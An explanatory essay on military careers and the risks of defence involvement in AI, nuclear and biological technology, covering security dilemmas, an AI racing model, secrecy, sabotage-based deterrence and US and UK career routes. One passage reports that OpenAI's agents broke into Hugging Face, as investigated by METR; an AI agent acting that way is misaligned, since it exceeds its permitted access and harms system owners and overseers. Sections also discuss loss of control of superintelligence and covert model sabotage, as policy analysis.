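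The delay is harder to defend. Gower took 30 years to reach a role leading on nuclear policy, and someone who joined in 2026 and progressed at the same rate would get there in 2056. States may well still have nuclear weapons then, so an officer who cares about those could perhaps wait. Waiting makes much less sense for AI if Christiano is right to expect much faster progress in 2027 and 2028.

A short period of service also has to justify the time it takes. Suppose a working life lasts 40 years and service takes four of them (both figures are illustrative). If those four years do no direct good, the training has to make each of the remaining 36 about 11% more useful to make up for them. That was an easy requirement for Gardiner, who expected to be unemployed, but it is harder to meet for someone who could take a good civilian job and learn there too.

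Service can also harm people in ways that the sum leaves out. Gardiner worked 85 to 100 hours a week at sea, at worst on four hours of broken sleep a day, and he is sure it took years off his life. Bruhn, Greenberg and colleagues (2023) found in *The Effects of Combat Deployments on Veterans' Outcomes* that American combat deployments increased injuries, combat deaths and disability payments, but had only limited effects on suicide, finances and education.

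### Whether anyone wants the skills

Leaving service early makes sense only if an employer doing useful work wants what the person has learned. The new head of High Impact Defense (HI-DEF), very probably Gardiner, has considered four ways to help.

He could offer general career advice, as Fogle did, and veterans might listen more readily to another veteran. But vacancies in effective altruism attract a great many applicants, and a veteran who has done quite different work will seldom look like the safest choice. Existing advisers could also bring him their questions about the military, and another advice service might duplicate what others do.

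He could instead ask funders and growing organisations what they need and look for officers who fit. He thinks promotion above roughly the rank of colonel depends increasingly on an officer's past posts and on politics at the top. Capable people with 30 years of management experience therefore leave all the time, and some might like to lead an ambitious project. But he is a lieutenant, and he would feel odd offering a job to a brigadier about 25 years his senior. He also doesn't know how to find the right officers, except by touring defence conferences, which would cost money.

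Another option is to put researchers in touch with officers. A researcher studying AI and the risk of war could get an answer that isn't in the literature with little effort, but can't see what the officers would gain. Much of the relevant knowledge is classified, some of it can't be shared with foreigners, and a clumsy question might alarm a counterintelligence officer, so the researcher would want to ask only people they already know.

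A newsletter and some sense of community would be the easiest option. He sees little harm in trying, though it would compete with the rest of the internet for attention and take time from the other options.

A defence analyst who works on AI safety replied that linking researchers with officers was the best of the four options. He thought officers interested in effective altruism would gain a good deal by learning how people in its organisations think and write. He was less worried about secrecy, since researchers seldom need to know where British submarines go. They are more likely to ask how AI might help to detect submarines in general, which plenty of unclassified material covers. He was least keen on general advice.

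Another commenter recommended early-career and mid-career officers over generals, who seemed less likely to fit in culturally, though senior officers might do well as founders. The same commenter warned that effective altruism has created far fewer jobs than newcomers expect, so HI-DEF could encourage veterans just before they discover that nobody will hire them. This warning matters for the whole short-service view.

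Military experience seems to suit security work best. HI-DEF's head says that his military experience is what makes him useful to his AI security team, and many people in the armed forces know how to protect secrets. Gardiner argues that in general operations work, charities keep reinventing methods that conventional organisations worked out long ago. He may be right, but a charity could also hire a civilian office manager who knows those methods. HI-DEF could learn a lot by recording which employers turn its veterans down and whom they hire instead.

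### Whether service changes people

Kovite came to respect hierarchy so much that she began to remember calling her old political theory professor "sir", though she never had. She thinks taking on a second set of values made her better at noticing when an unfamiliar view deserves a fairer hearing. But the change took years of active duty, and she wouldn't expect service in the reserves to produce it. The former Guardsman said it never happened to him.

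Studies of conscripts give mixed evidence on how military service affects personality. *Military Training and Personality Trait Development* (Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues, 2012) followed young German men and found that agreeableness rose less among military recruits than among similar men who did civilian service, and that the gap was still there five years later. Other traits changed in much the same way in both groups, as the British Psychological Society points out, so some of the maturity that people credit to the military may come with age. *Compulsory Military Service and Personality Development* (Schult and Sparfeldt, 2015) couldn't confirm that agreeableness rises less during military service, but it covered only 129 German men across military and civilian service and could easily have missed a small effect.

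Military service might also weaken a person's commitment to helping everyone equally. *Serving Countries, Shaping Views*, a discussion paper from July 2025, compares men in 21 European countries who had to serve with men who didn't have to because their country had suspended conscription. It reports more negative attitudes to immigrants among the conscripts, and no such difference among women of the same ages. Conscripts didn't choose to serve, and most had no prior commitment to helping strangers abroad, so volunteers like Gardiner may react differently. Still, anyone worried about this effect has a reason to leave early.

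### The ethics of encouraging people to enlist

Advisers who recommend military service also have to consider moral risk, which is the risk of doing something seriously wrong. *Filling the Ranks* (Parry and Easton, 2023) argues that recruitment exposes people to this risk. If a war is unjust, soldiers who kill in it act wrongly, even if nobody could fairly blame them. Some just-war theorists hold that a soldier who obeys the rules of war does no wrong, whichever side she fights on. Parry and Easton reply that almost any operation risks breaking those rules, and that nobody should be confident enough in the theory to ignore this risk.

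Parry and Easton give a reason for other people to care about her moral risk. They imagine waking up with a hazy memory of a wrongful assault, not knowing whether they were the victim or the attacker. Unless the injury was too severe, they would much rather learn that they had been the victim. They conclude that doing a serious wrong is bad for the wrongdoer, and that other people have a duty not to make it more likely.

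They think Britain fails in this duty. Of those who joined the British forces in 2021–22, 23% were under 18, and recruiters concentrate on poor areas. Recruits that young are more likely to end up in combat roles, where the moral risk is high, and are less equipped to handle that risk.

Parry and Easton question the usual defence that recruits benefit, because they doubt that the benefits are as clear as recruiters claim. They cite research suggesting that 30% of infantry veterans who left within four years of starting training were neither working nor in education. The Army may not be to blame, because it recruits many people who were already likely to struggle. Even so, four years in the infantry evidently differ from Gardiner's four years as a naval officer with a degree.

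Parry and Easton also argue that benefiting a recruit isn't enough to justify recruiting her. Suppose Angie needs vitamin C and is mildly allergic to apples, and Billy gives her an orange and apple smoothie. It does her more good than harm, but he could have given her orange juice. A recruiter likewise has to show that the recruit couldn't have got the same benefit with less risk. So enlisting can be right for her even when recruiting her is wrong, because the state could reform its army and its recruitment, and she can't.

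Much of this criticism does not apply to Kovite and Gardiner, who wrote for adults with other options and were frank about the drawbacks. Gardiner warns that a minority of colleagues hope for war so that they can seek glory in killing, and that readers might themselves be killed. HI-DEF's plans mostly concern people who have already served. But an adviser who suggests enlisting is still in Billy's position if another employer would teach the same skills with less moral risk. Suggesting the Navy to someone like Gardiner, who had few other offers, is easier to defend than suggesting it to a graduate who already has a place in the civil service.

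## The case that military involvement adds to the risks

People who would keep the military out of these problems worry more about how a recruit's work affects everyone else than about how service affects her. A defence ministry that takes up AI or dangerous pathogens may alarm its rivals, make talks with them harder, hide its own mistakes and lower its safety standards to save time. Conscientious staff may make the whole enterprise look respectable. These are separate causal claims, and some have much better evidence than others.

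### How defensive work alarms a rival

In a security dilemma, one state's defensive measures make other states feel less safe, so they arm in response. A state can start one without meaning any harm, because outsiders often can't tell defensive work from preparation for an attack. A laboratory that grows a pathogen to test a vaccine uses much of the same equipment as a weapons laboratory. An AI system that finds weaknesses in a country's own networks can also find them in other countries' networks. A foreign general who can't tell whether such work is defensive has good reason to assume that it isn't.

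Superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could make the problem much worse. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), states could face an intense security dilemma merely because the first to build it might be able to take over the world. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can.

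Katzke and Futerman (2024) made the most careful argument against such a project in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accepted the two assumptions behind a race to build superintelligence and argued that both count against racing. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, which means it would have to defeat even a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The second is that states are well informed and care most about their own survival. If both are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. They might launch a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, by hacking or with missiles, rather than wait for the project to finish.

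Katzke and Futerman argue that an American government could escape this danger in only three ways. Its rivals might not understand what was at stake, which contradicts the assumption that they are well informed. It might hide the project, though a project of the necessary size could hardly be hidden. Or its rivals might think they could win, in which case the race is close and America may lose it. Even the winner would be in danger, because a system that could beat a superpower's armed forces could also overwhelm its own makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, they would have enough power to do without elections and courts.

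The usual reply is that rivals will arm anyway, so restraint by one side only gives them the lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists this among the assumptions on which the case for racing depends. If nobody else is racing or likely to start, there is no urgent need to race. A moral case for racing, and not only a case that it is good for America, must also assume that an American victory would be much better for the world.

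China's published plans only modestly support the reply. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't made a concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state project would require. Chinese companies are more ambitious. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) notes that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed to a roadmap to superintelligence from Alibaba's chief executive, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. The published plans are also inconclusive because a secret military programme wouldn't appear in them.

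### A model of racing

Racing means that competitors cut safety work to get a technology first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple mathematical model of this.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI works with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster.

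A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks, so a team gains little by cutting corners when µ is large.

Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, neither of which knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and nothing goes wrong, so each has an expected value of 0.5. Now suppose one team cuts its safety to 0.8. Its chance of winning rises to 68% and its expected value rises to 0.68 × 0.8, or about 0.54, but the chance of a disaster rises from zero to about 14%.

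The other team has the same reason to cut safety, and both keep cutting until neither can gain by changing its choice alone, a point called a Nash equilibrium. The level of safety at this point is µ ÷ (e × n), where n is the number of teams. Here it is 0.5, so whichever team wins has an even chance of causing a disaster. Each team's expected value falls to 0.25, half of what it was when both were careful.

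The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster when µ is 1.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowledge can raise the risk because a team that learns it is weak has to take risks to have any chance, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. But at the lower level of enmity, teams that also know about their rivals are safer than teams that know only about themselves. So an intelligence agency that learns how far a rival has got could raise or lower the risk, depending partly on how hostile the two sides are.

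Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race does not include defence ministries, and companies could race in the same way. The case against military involvement therefore has to be that ministries make the race more dangerous. They probably do raise enmity between teams, since states fear conquest while companies fear financial losses. But a ministry that merged several companies into one national project would reduce the number of teams, and Armstrong and colleagues consider merging groups the most helpful way to do that. When no team knows any team's capability, the danger depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. Five companies with an enmity of 0.4 are therefore as dangerous as two national projects with an enmity of 1. If enmity between the companies were above 0.4, merging them into two national projects would reduce the danger in the model.

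Some of the model's assumptions fit states well, since few states could build such a system and they distrust each other. But the model also assumes that enmity never exceeds 1, which may understate how hostile states can be. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI. An official who meant the slogan literally would have an enmity above 1.

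The model's assumption of a single prize fits less well. A commentator at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts that the race has a clear end point, because Chinese developers would probably follow American ones closely, much as other countries followed America in building nuclear weapons. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but also questions whether it has a finish line that brings a permanent advantage. If second place is nearly as good as first, there is less reason to take risks to win. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a competitor down, but an army has its own reasons to want equipment that works.

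More importantly, unlike states, the teams can't talk, inspect, attack or decide not to build. In the worked case, a team gains by cutting safety even when its rival is perfectly careful, which makes restraint very hard to sustain. Katzke and Futerman think states are in a better position, a "trust dilemma" in which each state would rather that nobody built superintelligence and will race only if it expects others to. Inspections could then be enough to prevent a race, because a state that could see its rival holding back would want to hold back too.

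Governments' willingness to halt an AI race depends on how bad they think its outcome would be. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a moratorium can serve a state's own interest once the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefit of supremacy. According to the paper, the room for such an agreement still appears limited in 2026, though there are signs of change. Defence staff could improve the chances of an agreement by telling ministers plainly how likely a loss of control is, or reduce them by promising supremacy.

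### Treating AI as a matter of survival

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to national survival, which justifies secrecy and exceptional measures. Critics fear that officials who see AI this way will treat any agreement with a rival as weakness. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the language of a race from an actual race, though the first may lead to the second. They thought either could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely, and they looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

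Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in a forthcoming paper with several co-authors, one of whom wrote the Transformer article. Much of their evidence concerns people selling to the military. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited in the article, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI Manhattan Project and that his company needed billions from the government to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the defence contractor Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the "AI War". The Pentagon's request for AI money had by then risen from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

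The article's evidence of harm to cooperation is mostly anecdotes and expert opinion. In an AI plan published in the summer of 2025, the White House began by saying that the United States was in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Hawks in one country can plausibly help hawks in another this way, but the anecdote doesn't show that any safety rule would have passed without the plan.

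There is also good evidence that governments can negotiate over things they consider vital to survival. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons and agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. In September 2026 the American government announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). So the claim that securitisation closes off cooperation is too strong. Securitisation may narrow cooperation to what security officials care about, or delay it until both sides have something alarming to bargain with. Serious nuclear talks began only after both countries had built enormous arsenals, which is a bad precedent for a technology that might go wrong the first time.

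### Secrecy

Outsiders find many of the faults in a technology, but secrecy can prevent them from examining military AI. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, point out that the developer may keep its methods private to protect its business, while the armed forces may classify how they use the product. An independent engineer may then be unable to check either the model or the conditions it works in.

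The public knows how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face because outsiders at METR investigated and published their findings. If the same thing happened in a classified project, only people with security clearances could investigate, and they would quite possibly have an interest in the project's survival. Secret biological programmes have the same problem.

Secrecy also keeps voters out of decisions about AI. Katzke and Futerman note that a state racing to develop superintelligence would have to do so quickly and without public input. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported this figure.

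Defence officials can reply that publishing everything would be reckless. Thieves could steal a powerful AI model and remove its safeguards, and a detailed account of a dangerous pathogen might help someone make it. In the racing model, it can also be safer if teams don't know how capable each team is. The critics, however, are worried about secrecy over accidents and faults. A ministry could in principle disclose these while hiding what its systems can do, but this is hard in practice because a frank accident report usually reveals the system's capabilities.

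Secrecy in practice also doesn't leave rivals calmly ignorant, as it does in the model. People spread rumours when they lack information, as Altman's story about a Chinese Manhattan Project suggests. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a possible compromise, in which an AI inspector examines a rival's code on site and reports only whether the project complies with an agreement. They call the idea speculative, and both governments would first have to trust the inspector.

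### Lower standards in a hurry

Khlaaf and West give the most detailed account of how urgency can weaken safety standards. They begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed some of the first formal methods for judging technological risk. Starr suggested that nuclear power should give a person at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, roughly the risk of ordinary life. He thought engineers should calculate such risks and society should decide how much to accept. He did this work during a nuclear arms race, so an arms race doesn't have to abolish safety limits.

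Engineers turn a limit like this into a requirement they can test. The strictest of four common levels allows a safety function to fail between once in 100,000 and once in 10,000 times it is needed, and the loosest allows between once in 100 and once in ten. The engineers then write a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place.

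Khlaaf and West think AI companies have borrowed these words and dropped much of their meaning. A company may test a model on general puzzles, or have staff try to provoke harmful answers, and call the result a safety case. Neither exercise shows how often the model will fail when it helps to choose targets in a war. They cite an Israeli system that used mobile phone data to estimate how many civilians were in an area, without allowing for phones that were switched off or children who had none. They also criticise the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was set up to find ways to evaluate large AI models, because it tested general capabilities and led to a new unit for rapid experimentation.

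Chatham House (2023), a British think tank, warned that governments in a race might side-step some ethical rules if an advantage seemed urgent enough. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast a possible AI race with the first atomic test. Some scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. The test went ahead after calculations put the risk below that. Officials who accepted a 10% risk of losing control of superintelligence would be accepting a risk more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

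However, much of this evidence supports the case for working inside defence institutions. Khlaaf and West blame AI companies and some AI safety organisations for weakening the standards, and want the armed forces to keep their old ones. They also consider talk of existential risk from AI speculative and think it has helped to justify the hurry. If they are right, an experienced military safety engineer is valuable in preventing catastrophe, while an enthusiastic newcomer from the AI safety movement might add to the risk.

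Military bureaucracy may also slow the adoption of AI. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) found that many armed forces lacked clear safety or ethical standards for buying and developing AI, but expected organisational habits, difficult dealings with technology companies and well-publicised failures to delay its adoption. Even with weak standards, an institution that adopts AI slowly might do less damage than one that adopts it quickly under standards that are better on paper.

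### Lending a good name

A dangerous project may get money and approval more easily if respected people who are openly worried about the risks work on it. 80,000 Hours warns applicants about this risk of lending legitimacy.

Khlaaf and West describe something similar when they warn of systems with only a "veneer of safety". An official sees a familiar term such as "safety case", assumes that engineers have done the usual work and approves the system. A familiar name on the staff list might reassure officials in the same way, but this is an inference, and there is little direct evidence about people. The critics would have a strong point if approval files showed that officials often cite the presence of safety staff but seldom cite anything those staff changed.

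The reply is that a project with enough political backing will go ahead without her, and with nobody to raise the alarm. This argument holds if ministers have already decided on the project. It is weaker while they are still deciding, when the refusal of several well-known experts could affect the decision.

### Weapons that armed forces already own

It is hardly possible to keep the military out of nuclear weapons, since several states already have them and soldiers already guard them. Warning systems would still exist if careful people refused to work on them. For nuclear risk, the objection can therefore apply only to new weapons, new missions and new technology.

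AI in nuclear systems falls into this last group, and Maas and colleagues judged it more dangerous than autonomous weapons, which get most of the publicity. They thought autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe soon (defined as at least a million deaths across several regions within a few years), given how many states could make and what they would cost. AI in or around nuclear weapons had much greater potential to do so, because one mistaken warning or misjudged attack could start a war with weapons that already exist. Armed forces create this danger by adding AI to their systems, and only they can remove it.

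### Whether threats can restrain a project

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues reply with the more ambitious claim that armed forces can stop a reckless race by threatening to sabotage it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired a national commission that called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. Their co-author, Alexandr Wang, paid for the newspaper advertisement. None of them is hostile to military AI, yet they reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence almost as firmly as Katzke and Futerman do. They argue that satellites could easily spot the site and that China would respond before the project produced results.

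Hendrycks and colleagues call their alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable the project. They would begin with espionage, then move on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training, and then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies. If those failed, they would use missiles. Data centres above ground can't be defended against hypersonic missiles, and burying one could make construction take three to five times as long. Because every government would know this, none would try to dominate the others through AI. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend agreed rules on escalation, data centres far from cities, and inspections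 that distinguish threatening projects from ordinary services.

Katzke and Futerman describe the same attacks on data centres as a possible route to war between great powers. The two papers agree about what a frightened rival might do but disagree about whether fear of that response would stop the project in time. Nuclear deterrence has an advantage because nobody could mistake the destruction of a city for an accident. Training runs are unpredictable, so covert sabotage can pass for an ordinary fault, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider an advantage. But sabotage that the victim mistakes for a fault can only delay a project. To deter anyone, the saboteur has to make its responsibility known, which brings back the risk of retaliation.

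It may also be hard to tell which projects should be sabotaged. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which would make inspections practical. But *Superintelligence Strategy* describes several private companies as already running projects that aim at superintelligence, and such companies also sell AI to the public. An inspector might find that the same data centre answers customers' questions by day and trains a far more powerful model at night.

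Even so, the argument somewhat weakens a blanket objection to military involvement. Agreements to hold back need people who can detect cheating, and Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a treaty would survive without verification or the threat of force. Intelligence analysts and cyber specialists could provide some of both without their ministry building superintelligence itself. Someone can therefore accept the need for deterrence and still oppose a state superintelligence project.

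### The institution and the person

Most of these arguments are about what a defence ministry does. They don't necessarily count against a person who works there, because the ministry usually does much the same thing whether or not that person joins. Chinese planners, for example, react to American budgets, weapons and data centres, but are unlikely to react to who is appointed deputy head of testing.

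A defence worker's job matters more than her employer. If she speeds up the development of a secret AI weapon, she adds directly to the security dilemma, however worried she is about the risks. She may reduce the danger if she tests the weapon and has the authority to delay it, or if she designs inspections that would let two governments trust an agreement. An official who calls every foreign advance a threat to national survival helps to create the securitised attitude that critics fear.

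Because of secrecy rules, someone who joins a programme to watch for mistakes may find one and be legally unable to tell anyone who could correct it. Before accepting the job, she could ask whether she would have a protected way to report problems to an inspector or a legislature, and whether anyone has used it without ruining their career.

Someone can also oppose a state-led race and still want careful people inside it if it happens. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) treats preventing authoritarian states from dominating the world through AI as a key American priority. But it argues that the leaders of any such project should be able to abandon rapid development if they receive compelling evidence that it can't be done safely. They would need procedures for an emergency pause and plans for negotiating with adversaries. People inside the project would have to write the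 procedures, collect the evidence and take it to people who have staked their careers on success.

That is a good reason to fill those posts once a project exists, but a poor reason to help get the project approved, because people may not follow the procedures when a rival appears to be six months behind.

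## Career routes and what each lets a person influence

It matters how long it takes to get one of these posts and how much the post lets a person decide. Most of the programmes below are American. Several changed in 2026, so the details are worth checking again before planning a career around one.

### Specialist posts in uniform

In October 2025 the US Army created a career field for AI officers, coded 49B. Only officers with a few years of service could apply, according to DefenseScoop's *Army creates AI career field, pathway for officers to join* (2025), and applications were open for about a month from 5 January 2026. The Army planned to move those selected into the field by 1 October 2026 and expected them to finish the transition the following year. They get graduate-level training, and applicants with advanced technical degrees had the best chance of selection, according to *Army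 Creates New AI, Machine Learning Career Path*, published by AUSA, the Army's professional association.

A 49B officer helps to set up and manage the Army's AI systems. She might find that a model makes more mistakes when its data are old, and tell her commander not to rely on it. The commander can overrule her, and she has no say in whether the Army uses AI for targeting. The Marine Corps also trains some AI specialists through a fellowship with the Naval Postgraduate School, but it chose only three people for the latest group (U.S. Marine Corps, *FY26-2 Artificial Intelligence Fellowship Selection Results*, 2026).

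Officers who work with nuclear weapons have much responsibility for safety but little say in policy. A young American officer may spend her first tour in an underground launch centre or on a missile submarine. She can follow procedures exactly and report faults, but she will probably operate and maintain these systems for 10 to 20 years before anyone asks her opinion of the policy. The US Army's FA52 specialism, which covers nuclear weapons and countering weapons of mass destruction, brings officers closer to policy. They transfer into it after several years in another branch and mostly work in headquarters and defence agencies.

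Chemical and biological defence has separate careers for planners and scientists. Chemical Corps officers plan how troops will detect contamination, protect themselves and clean up afterwards. The Army also commissions scientists with doctorates in subjects such as microbiology, and some of them work at the institute at Fort Detrick. A scientist there can decide how to run an experiment safely, but usually not which threats the programme studies.

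Because the service chooses an officer's postings, even an AI specialist may spend three years on a supply database.

Britain opened a faster route into military cyber jobs in 2025. Recruits do about a month of basic training and three months of specialist training, and starting pay is over £40,000. They learn to defend networks, a skill that AI companies also need.

### Reserves and direct commissions

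People with technical careers can skip some of the years as a junior officer. The US Army used to give direct commissions to fewer than 50 people a year, mostly doctors, lawyers and chaplains. In early 2026 it extended the scheme to more people in fields such as AI, cyber and space, according to Task & Purpose's *The Army hopes to lure civilian tech workers*. The Army wanted people with three to five years in technology, who would join as lieutenants or captains. Officials said they had cut the process from about 18 months to six. Recruits must still pass medical and security checks, and they do the same specialist training as other officers in their branch. They then have the same limited authority as other lieutenants and captains.

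The Navy wants more senior people. Its Navy Innovation Unit combines 15 existing reservists with ten newcomers, who will become lieutenant commanders or commanders (Harper, 2026, *Navy's new innovation unit seen as key pipeline*). Ben Kohlmann, who is in charge of Navy personnel policy, said the newcomers would be founders and chief executives with a chance to "go run wild within our systems". About 300 people applied for the ten places.

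The best-known of these schemes is the Army Reserve's Detachment 201, which makes technology executives lieutenant colonels, a rank career officers usually need more than a decade to reach. The first four members, from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, joined in June 2025. Three more joined in June 2026, including the chief technology officer of Cloudflare. Members must serve at least 112 hours a year and can work remotely, according to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*.

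Detachment 201 advises generals and has no formal power to make decisions. Its first members helped place software developers in combat units, identify bottlenecks in munitions production and adapt self-driving technology for robots at sea and in the air, according to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). None of the work the Army has described was mainly about preventing AI accidents or misuse. A member worried about these risks could raise them with a general, which most captains could not do, but the Army chooses the members and their tasks.

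Britain has had a similar body, the Engineer and Logistic Staff Corps, since 1865. It gives senior people from industry unpaid reserve commissions so that they can advise the Army.

### Conflicts of interest

Detachment 201's members can keep their civilian jobs, and some of their companies sell to the armed forces. One member, Shyam Sankar, is chief technology officer of Palantir, which won an $823 million Army contract for intelligence software. He reportedly holds shares and options worth more than $200 million. Andrew Bosworth of Meta joined while the company was opening its AI models to military use. MeriTalk reported that in July 2025 the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the appointments.

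The Army's reply has become stronger over time. In June 2025 a spokesman said only that the executives would not make buying decisions, and the Army did not require them to stay out of all defence business. A year later, another spokesman told DefenseScoop that members must withdraw from any matter that affects their finances. They also file confidential financial disclosures and take yearly ethics training, and a lawyer reviews each task. The law bars them from choosing suppliers. The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said Sankar could not work on any AI programme as a reservist and had mostly helped manage talent.

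If the Army enforces these rules, Sankar can't steer a contract to Palantir. The rules are less effective against self-interested general advice. Federal law bars officials from taking part in a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect their finances, according to an ethics agreement published by the Office of Government Ethics (2025). A strategy to buy many more autonomous systems may be too broad to count as a particular matter, though it would enlarge the market for everyone who makes them. Senator Elizabeth Warren used this argument against Michael Obadal, a nominee for a senior Army post who planned to keep his shares in the defence contractor Anduril. She said he should sell them because withdrawing from some decisions would not be enough.

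The first members of Detachment 201 influenced the Army's basic strategies for autonomous systems and counter-drone technology, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). The article doesn't specify who worked on what, and the members' financial disclosures are confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether anyone had a conflict of interest. Publishing a list of each member's tasks and recusals, with secret details removed, would address much of the criticism.

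Miller also defended putting the advisers in uniform, saying troops respond differently to an adviser who wears one and can be sent to war with them. That may be true, but a civilian adviser could examine a supply chain just as well. The conflict of interest matters for catastrophic risk because someone whose shares rise when the Army adopts AI quickly is badly placed to recommend waiting, even if he is sincere.

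### The civil service and the laboratories

By November 2026, the Pentagon's main AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), had become the Super Intelligence Office on President Trump's orders, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). Experts have urged the office to share more information with the public, as the CDAO used to, which would also help applicants.

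The office has also changed leaders often. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley Emerges as Top Candidate for Pentagon CDAO Role*, reports that Douglas Matty took over in April 2025 and left that December, and that an acting head replaced him. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named Cameron Stanley to lead the office in January 2026. A junior employee may therefore have to win over a new boss every year.

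According to the War Department (the administration's name for the Pentagon), Hegseth told Stanley's team to measure how quickly the department deploys AI, and he listed testing among the barriers to remove. When Stanley's office, the CDAO, sought a chief AI architect, it wrote in *Chief AI Architect* that the job "isn't about writing policy; it's about shipping capability". An architect could still do some good, because whoever builds the shared systems can decide what they record and who has access. But she would have to do it without slowing anyone down much, since her employer measures success by speed.

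Other defence offices do hire people to look for risks. The War Media Activity in Maryland advertised for an AI risk and ethics specialist on USAJOBS, the federal government's recruitment site. The post was at GS-12, a middle grade, and open only to US citizens. Applicants needed a degree in mathematics, statistics or actuarial science, or equivalent study and experience, and a year of relevant work at the grade below or its equivalent. They also had to be eligible for a Secret clearance.

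The specialist assesses AI systems for problems such as sabotaged training data and model failures, and recommends changes to the organisation's leaders. She also attends department-wide meetings on responsible AI. She can't veto a system, and her media organisation's work has little to do with nuclear command. The job might suit someone who wants to learn how the Pentagon manages risk before applying for a post that matters more.

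80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* usually advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, because reaching a senior one usually takes a long time. It is more positive about entering at a higher level after building a career elsewhere. It also says that 80,000 Hours has recommended few Defense Department jobs because they could do significant harm. This is more cautious than 80,000 Hours' review of national security careers, so reading only one of the two might give the wrong impression of its advice.

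Laboratory scientists usually need a degree in a relevant science, and often a doctorate. In Britain, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory runs Porton Down and hires mostly British nationals, who have to pass security vetting. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's warheads, has belonged to the Ministry of Defence since 2021, so its staff are closer to being defence personnel than the contractor staff at Los Alamos. Scientists choose methods and tell officials whether a detector, vaccine or warhead will work. Ministers can ignore that advice, but few have the expertise to judge these technical questions themselves.

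### Teaching and fellowships

A small number of officers teach at military colleges. The US Army paid for one officer to take a three-year doctorate at the University of Tennessee. He then taught at West Point for three years before returning to an ordinary Army post. Some of his colleagues stayed at West Point much longer. Civilian academics can teach officers too. At the Defence Academy in Shrivenham, staff from King's College London teach British officers preparing for more senior jobs.

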